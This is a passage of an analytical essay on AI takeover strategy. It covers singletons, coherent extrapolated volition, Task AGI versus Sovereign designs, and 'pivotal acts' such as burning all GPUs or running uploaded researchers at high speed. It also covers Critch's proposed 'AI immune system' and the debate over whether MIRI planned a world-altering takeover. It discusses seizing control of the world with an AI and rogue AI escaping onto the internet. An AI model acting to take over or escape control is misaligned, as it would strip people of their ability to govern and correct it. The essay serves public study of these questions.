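He supported this with an argument from physics. Negentropy measures how far a system is from equilibrium, and so how much useful work it can still do. Wei Dai took it to increase with the square of mass, as the entropy of a black hole does. Two equal masses worth 1 each when separate are then worth 4 together. Owners of masses A and B have A² and B² apart, but (A + B)² if they combine. If they share this in proportion to the mass each contributed, the first gets A(A + B), which is always more than A², and the second gains in the same way. Competitors would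 therefore have good reason to stay close to the rest of the mass instead of scattering, and to merge if they trusted each other to share the gains. A strong competitor would also have good reason to conquer the rest.

The argument concerns civilisations that have used up easier ways to grow, so it has little bearing on the first years after a hard takeoff. The claim that a singleton can't turn back into competition is also too strong. Another commenter replied that a singleton could do so if it wanted company.

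The more plausible half of Wei Dai's argument is still a problem for withdrawal. If the AI leaves completely, people go back to competing, and one of them may eventually build another singleton with worse goals, but an AI that stays to prevent this hasn't withdrawn. Yudkowsky's condition that the AI should vanish only when people no longer need it would solve this if humanity had by then become able to prevent a takeover itself. In the 2004 document, he described CEV as a breathing space in which people could grow up before eventually voting directly on their own future.

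### Fixed goals and fixed outcomes

If the AI vanishes but leaves behind rules that nobody can change, people still live under its decisions, as they would under a dead king's constitution that nobody could amend. Whether anyone can revise what the AI did matters more than whether it is still present.

Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to keep the same values through a billion changes to its own code. Whether this would lock society in place depends on what those values are. An AI with the permanent goal of keeping everyone smiling would prevent much social change, while one with the permanent goal of doing what people would want on reflection could let society change as people did. Even an AI with no lasting goals could lock society in place permanently by setting the rules and destroying the means of changing them before it shut down.

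This is why Yudkowsky declined to start with an AI that gives each individual his own wish, though his sympathies were individualist. Humanity could use a collective procedure to choose an individual one, but it couldn't later switch from an individual procedure to a collective one. If the AI started with individual wishes, its programmers would have permanently settled how people may affect one another and who counts as a person. Yudkowsky's example is a six-month-old baby, whose mind may contain no wish to become an adult. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's wishes might turn the baby into something that never became human.

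He was equally wary of letting present-day people veto the future. Most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by something in the America of 2000, and even many abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. *Eutopia is Scary* likewise argues that a successful future would shock people of the twenty-first century if they arrived without time to adapt. A Last Judge who rejected whatever shocked him might prevent moral progress as well as disasters.

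But an open future doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that 80% of humanity would be selfish even on reflection and would vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to write a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated volition would adopt one itself, perhaps binding all its successors forever. So he accepts some lock-in, as long as the programmers don't choose it. Future generations might still object, since they would have no more say than if the programmers had chosen. Wei Dai thought that some human values, such as the taste for salt and sugar, were accidents of history that didn't deserve a permanent place in a singleton's goals.

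Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also advises against choosing a final destination. It uses "viatopia" to mean a society equipped to steer itself towards a very good future. It contrasts this with utopianism, which aims at a particular end state, and with "protopianism", which solves problems one at a time and may sacrifice long-term flourishing for quick gains. CEV also leaves the destination open, but it relies on an AI to predict what people would choose, while Forethought emphasises society's own ability to choose.

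By that standard, Yudkowsky's better rules would be acceptable only if people could still amend them, but making every rule easy to amend would be risky. If a simple majority could repeal the rule against seizing absolute power, a would-be dictator would need to win a majority only once.

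## One limited act to remove the danger

By the mid-2010s Yudkowsky had come to think that the builders of the first powerful AI should probably use it for one limited job that ends the immediate danger, and leave the long-term future until later, rather than have it set the rules for everyone. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation he co-founded, had recently become more interested in AIs of this kind. A commenter under Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, remembered a deliberate switch in about 2016 from aiming for an AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition to aiming for a much more modest machine, good at science and engineering, that would stabilise the world while people solved the rest of the problem.

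### An AI that takes orders

The modest machine is a Task AGI (artificial general intelligence). Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, defines it in *Task-directed AGI* as an AGI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can finish with bounded effort. If it is told to paint a car pink, it paints one car and stops. Bostrom calls such a machine a "genie" and contrasts it with a Sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. An AI running coherent extrapolated volition would be a Sovereign.

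A Task AGI might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they meant, before it starts and while it works. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its builders have to describe only the job. Specifying that it should cure cancer without killing the patients is still hard, but perhaps easier than specifying everything that matters. According to the entry, this takes the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

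Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the gain was worth much. In the discussion under the entry, he argued that people could not keep giving instructions for every decision, especially once they needed an AI's help to decide and that AI needed instructions too. He preferred an AI that predicts what a person would tell it to do and only occasionally checks. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make someone a burrito without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought a Sovereign was probably much harder to build. But he allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case a Sovereign might be only 1% harder and the case for starting with a Task AGI would be fairly weak.

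It also has a serious drawback, which is that the people controlling the AI may be tempted to take power for themselves. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* gives the example of directors who declare themselves God-Emperors. The builders of a Sovereign face this temptation mainly during development, when they may not yet have more power than anyone else. Once it is running, it no longer takes their orders. The operators of a Task AGI face the temptation every time they use it. A team that gives a harmless order one day can give a harmful one the next, and so can whoever replaces the team. Adding overseers doesn't remove the problem, because they can be tempted too. Yudkowsky's earlier answer, that a designer need not build human corruptibility into an AI, doesn't help here, because corruptible humans still control the AI. This is one reason Arbital recommends building a Sovereign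 eventually, though not first.

### What counts as pivotal

A job worth this risk has to change a great deal. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes too, but researchers kept needing a precise word for the actions that win. By late 2021 they were using it only for good events that guarantee a win or drastically raise the chance of one.

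The entry explains the threshold with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good ones and black for disastrous ones, and the dealer keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, while one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

Yudkowsky wanted to keep the term narrow because people are tempted to stretch it. Someone with an AI safety grant may prefer to write a paper on driverless trucks and unemployment because he knows he can finish it. He can then argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to race to build AI. Each step may be true, but the paper is only one small influence among thousands. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't count either, because the alignment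 problem would remain. Making people much more intelligent could count, and so could preventing anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence.

People still used the term more loosely. Raemon (2022) complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that they were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, answered that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, a six-year delay is enough if a second project is certain to succeed provided humanity survives that long. Raemon had found that the people he corrected usually had no such project.

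Another commenter wanted to drop the term because it encourages people to look for heroic deeds. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe by adding many layers of protection, so that a failure in one place doesn't spread, rather than by one grand intervention. Bensinger thought this argument was too general, since people can't use a rule of thumb about complex systems to recognize an exception. He is right, but the commenter has found a weakness in the definition. Forty acts that each add one percentage point are worth as much as one act that adds forty, if the gains add up. The definition leads people to overlook the forty small acts, which makes sense only if small gains usually don't add up.

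### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

Arbital's most detailed example, which involves no attack on anybody, uses a Task AGI that can design molecular machinery but is not allowed to model human minds in much detail. The operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, quickly and with as little error as possible. They then upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed.

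In one calendar week, each researcher would have 10,000 weeks to think, or about 192 years, and the fifty together would have about 9,600. A project with half a million ordinary researchers could put in the same number of hours in a week, but none of them could build on more than a week of earlier work. The uploads could spend decades on an idea, discover that it was wrong and start again. If their project were six months ahead of its rivals, they would have 5,000 years to think before anyone caught up.

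They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, as the entry acknowledges. The act counts as pivotal because it replaces a rushed attempt with an unhurried one. But the device has to work the first time, and Arbital's list of unsolved problems for Task AGI includes how to specify a simulation accurate enough that the person in it isn't psychotic. Supervision would be difficult too, because if someone outside took a minute to answer a question, the researcher who asked it would wait about a week. The operators would in effect have to trust fifty people who could outthink everyone else on Earth, so the temptation that worried Yudkowsky would pass to the uploads.

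Bensinger liked a version of this plan in which thousands of fast copies also monitor AGI projects around the world and step in before anything dangerous happens. He thought this was more targeted than destroying property on a large scale. The uploads would then be acting as a police force, and would have to do so permanently unless they found something to replace it.

### Burning the GPUs

Yudkowsky's best-known example, burning all the world's GPUs (the processors on which AI systems run), is much cruder. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts powerful enough to stop every other AGI from destroying the world but so limited that an AI able to do them would be safe simply because it is weak. He thought using a language model to improve public debate would be pleasant but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months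 later, whereas burning the GPUs would.

Yudkowsky added that he didn't advocate this. It was a mild overestimate of the power the real act would need, and he chose it partly so that he could disown it if anyone was outraged. He later said he had used the phrase "to be frank about these things being scary".

Even as an illustration, burning GPUs has a practical flaw. Wei Dai pointed out that everyone would start building new ones and the race would restart the next day. To prevent that, the project would have to burn the new GPUs too, or control or watch the factories. Such an act would be limited only if something else soon removed the danger.

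### Critch's objection and the replies

In April 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, set out the reasoning he had heard from people who favoured such acts. They argued that AGI could kill everyone if its makers don't align it very carefully, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one eventually. The first group should therefore use its AGI to shut down the rest by force. Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he would say "the world", rather than the first group, lets the other projects continue. He denied that the conclusion follows, because a company with a powerful AI has other ways to use its position. Well before AGI, it will probably have some surprising and alarming capability that it can show to influential outsiders who had thought it impossible, and they can help to regulate everyone.

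This depends on the outsiders acting in time. Critch thought that frightening technology would make them easier to persuade, and he urged people who had given up on some group to try again. Bensinger was much more pessimistic, expecting AGI to destroy the world within a few years of becoming possible, and he thought humanity was nowhere near taking the matter seriously. Neither had much evidence about how governments behave after a demonstration of that kind. Even so, Critch is right that the danger from other projects shows only that somebody should restrain them, without settling who should do it.

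Critch also thought that intending to shut down everyone else would do harm long before anyone had the means. Other institutions would not want to work with such a company. Its own staff would begin to distrust one another as it grew, since anyone with ordinary opinions might look like a future defector. If it acquired a powerful technology, it would be under pressure to use it before its competitors could defend themselves. Departing employees would reveal the plan, and rival laboratories would race harder and take more risks because they feared for their property and perhaps their lives. Hanson had made a similar charge in 2008, that announcing such a plan is an act of war, and Critch worked out the consequences for a company.

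Bensinger replied that "safer" has two meanings. A project that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but a disaster from some cause may become more likely. His example was the FDA, which restricted tests for COVID-19 early in the pandemic. This prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. He also objected to making the subject shameful, because even someone who sees only a 10% chance that a pivotal act will be necessary should want people to have discussed it carefully beforehand.

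The second point is persuasive and compatible with most of what Critch wrote, because people can study an emergency power in public without a company secretly planning to use one. The COVID example is weaker support, because it concerns an authority that was too cautious with its own powers, whereas Critch was worried about a private group taking powers nobody had given it.

Another commenter argued that the company's intentions hardly matter, because once it has an aligned AGI, it can ask the AGI whether to act alone, and the AGI will talk it out of a bad plan or into a good one. If the AGI really is aligned, that would be reassuring when the company decides, but it doesn't help in the years before, when rivals have only the company's intentions to judge by.

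### A pivotal process

Critch wanted humanity to have some way to disable hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely. He thought this was safer than using explosives, but he didn't want the companies that develop AGI to plan or build the tools for doing it.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) proposed a different route to the same result. His example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network of devices that can physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He thought the process would be safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it would frighten fewer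 people and wouldn't require a laboratory whose staff were willing to break into other companies. Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough. Yudkowsky concluded from this that somebody needs to carry out a strong one, but Critch thought no single group should attempt it.

In a scathing reply, Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe "the world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He wrote that proposals sound less frightening when they are vague, so nobody can tell whether Critch's is less frightening until it is more definite. Another commenter wondered what the system would do if its operators were in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

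These are fair questions, and Critch's example doesn't answer them. But the same questions apply to a pivotal act, which also needs somebody to watch the computers afterwards. When several states share the work, at least one of them can refuse to take part in an abuse.

Bensinger objected instead that a plan with many participants has more places to fail, and that each extra step slows down the careful project while careless ones carry on. He welcomed discussion of processes, but if the future turned out well, he gave them only a 2–5% chance of being the reason. One of his critics gave almost the same figure for planned pivotal acts. Both figures were guesses, and the two disagreed mostly because they expected different things of AGI. Bensinger expected an invention that suddenly makes a great deal possible, as a working nuclear bomb did, which would leave little time for a process. His critic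 expected smoother change, which many modest efforts could redirect.

### Did MIRI plan to take over the world?

In late 2025, Wei Dai wrote that MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, had wanted in about 2013 to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world" and so reduce the risk of extinction. Dai had opposed the organisation's plans since 2004. After discussions with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, he changed the description to a "world-altering Friendly AI".

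In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to make a Friendly AI and then making one. By October 2013 he was less attached to doing it himself. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said the work didn't necessarily have to happen "in MIRI's basement". But he wanted the project to start with far more concern for safety than he saw anywhere at the time.

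Taylor thought the later writing on Task AGI and pivotal acts at least advised other people to consider taking over the world with an aligned AI. She recalled suggesting at MIRI that an AI might make billions of dollars, and being told that the act had to be much bigger. She also cited Arbital's warning about temptation as an admission that the operators would hold enormous power. She was unsure to what extent MIRI expected to carry out such an act itself.

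Habryka answered that there is a "huge enormous gulf" between trying to take over the world and telling whoever is going to build a powerful AI anyway, preferably someone with as much legitimacy as possible, to upload some researchers or prevent hostile superintelligences. He gives such advice all the time. The difference is real as far as MIRI's guilt is concerned, but it is a difference between advising and acting, and somebody still has to prevent every hostile superintelligence on Earth. Yudkowsky more or less asked Hanson in 2008 whether doing that amounts to taking over the world.

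Wei Dai thought the original plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team could never be confident that it had found every hidden problem, so the plan was pointless for a careful team, which would never switch the machine on, and reckless for any team that did. A commenter said he would still want a team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had worked out a decent way to govern the result. Wei Dai replied that in cryptography, experts have published security proofs for widely used systems, invited the whole field to attack them, and still found years later that an assumption was wrong. A small team working fast and in secret would have a harder problem and fewer critics. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, gave what seems to be the only available defense of the plan, that everyone knew it was very bad but thought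 the alternatives were worse.

MIRI has since turned to one of those alternatives. Habryka described MIRI as still working on a pivotal act, namely an international ban on AI, perhaps followed by a programme to increase human intelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that it doesn't matter whether good or bad people win the AI race, because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the preferences they want. They think humanity can stop the race, and that doing so might not be very hard.

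Habryka stretches the term slightly. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and a ban alone would just buy time. Adding the intelligence programme supplies the second half that Bensinger required. The plan also looks a lot like Critch's pivotal process, since many governments would have to agree to it and enforce it. Yudkowsky's own side now has to answer his questions about monitoring and about countries that refuse.

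### Necessity again

In 2008 Yudkowsky gave his imagined ruler unlimited power so that the ruler could not excuse anything as necessary. A pivotal act makes that excuse available again, because its whole purpose is to deal with rivals and its tools are so imprecise that the hope stated on Arbital is only for "acceptable amounts of collateral damage". If the choice really is between forcing other projects to stop and letting everyone die, necessity is a very good reason to stop them.

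Every project can make this argument. Wei Dai remarked that people tend to think of themselves as careful and of others as reckless. Two laboratories that think this way will each conclude that they must shut down the other. Because the argument is equally valid for both, an outsider can't use it to decide which one to support, or whether to stop both.

Necessity should also stop being a justification once the danger ends, but a Task AGI makes it hard to say when that is. Knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI would survive the destruction of the hardware, so the operators could always say they needed to keep watch a little longer. Reay's interim plan would have required such a watch until people reached a decision. Fifty fast researchers might end the emergency by solving the alignment problem. The operators would then have no rivals to fear but would still have a machine that did whatever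 they told it.
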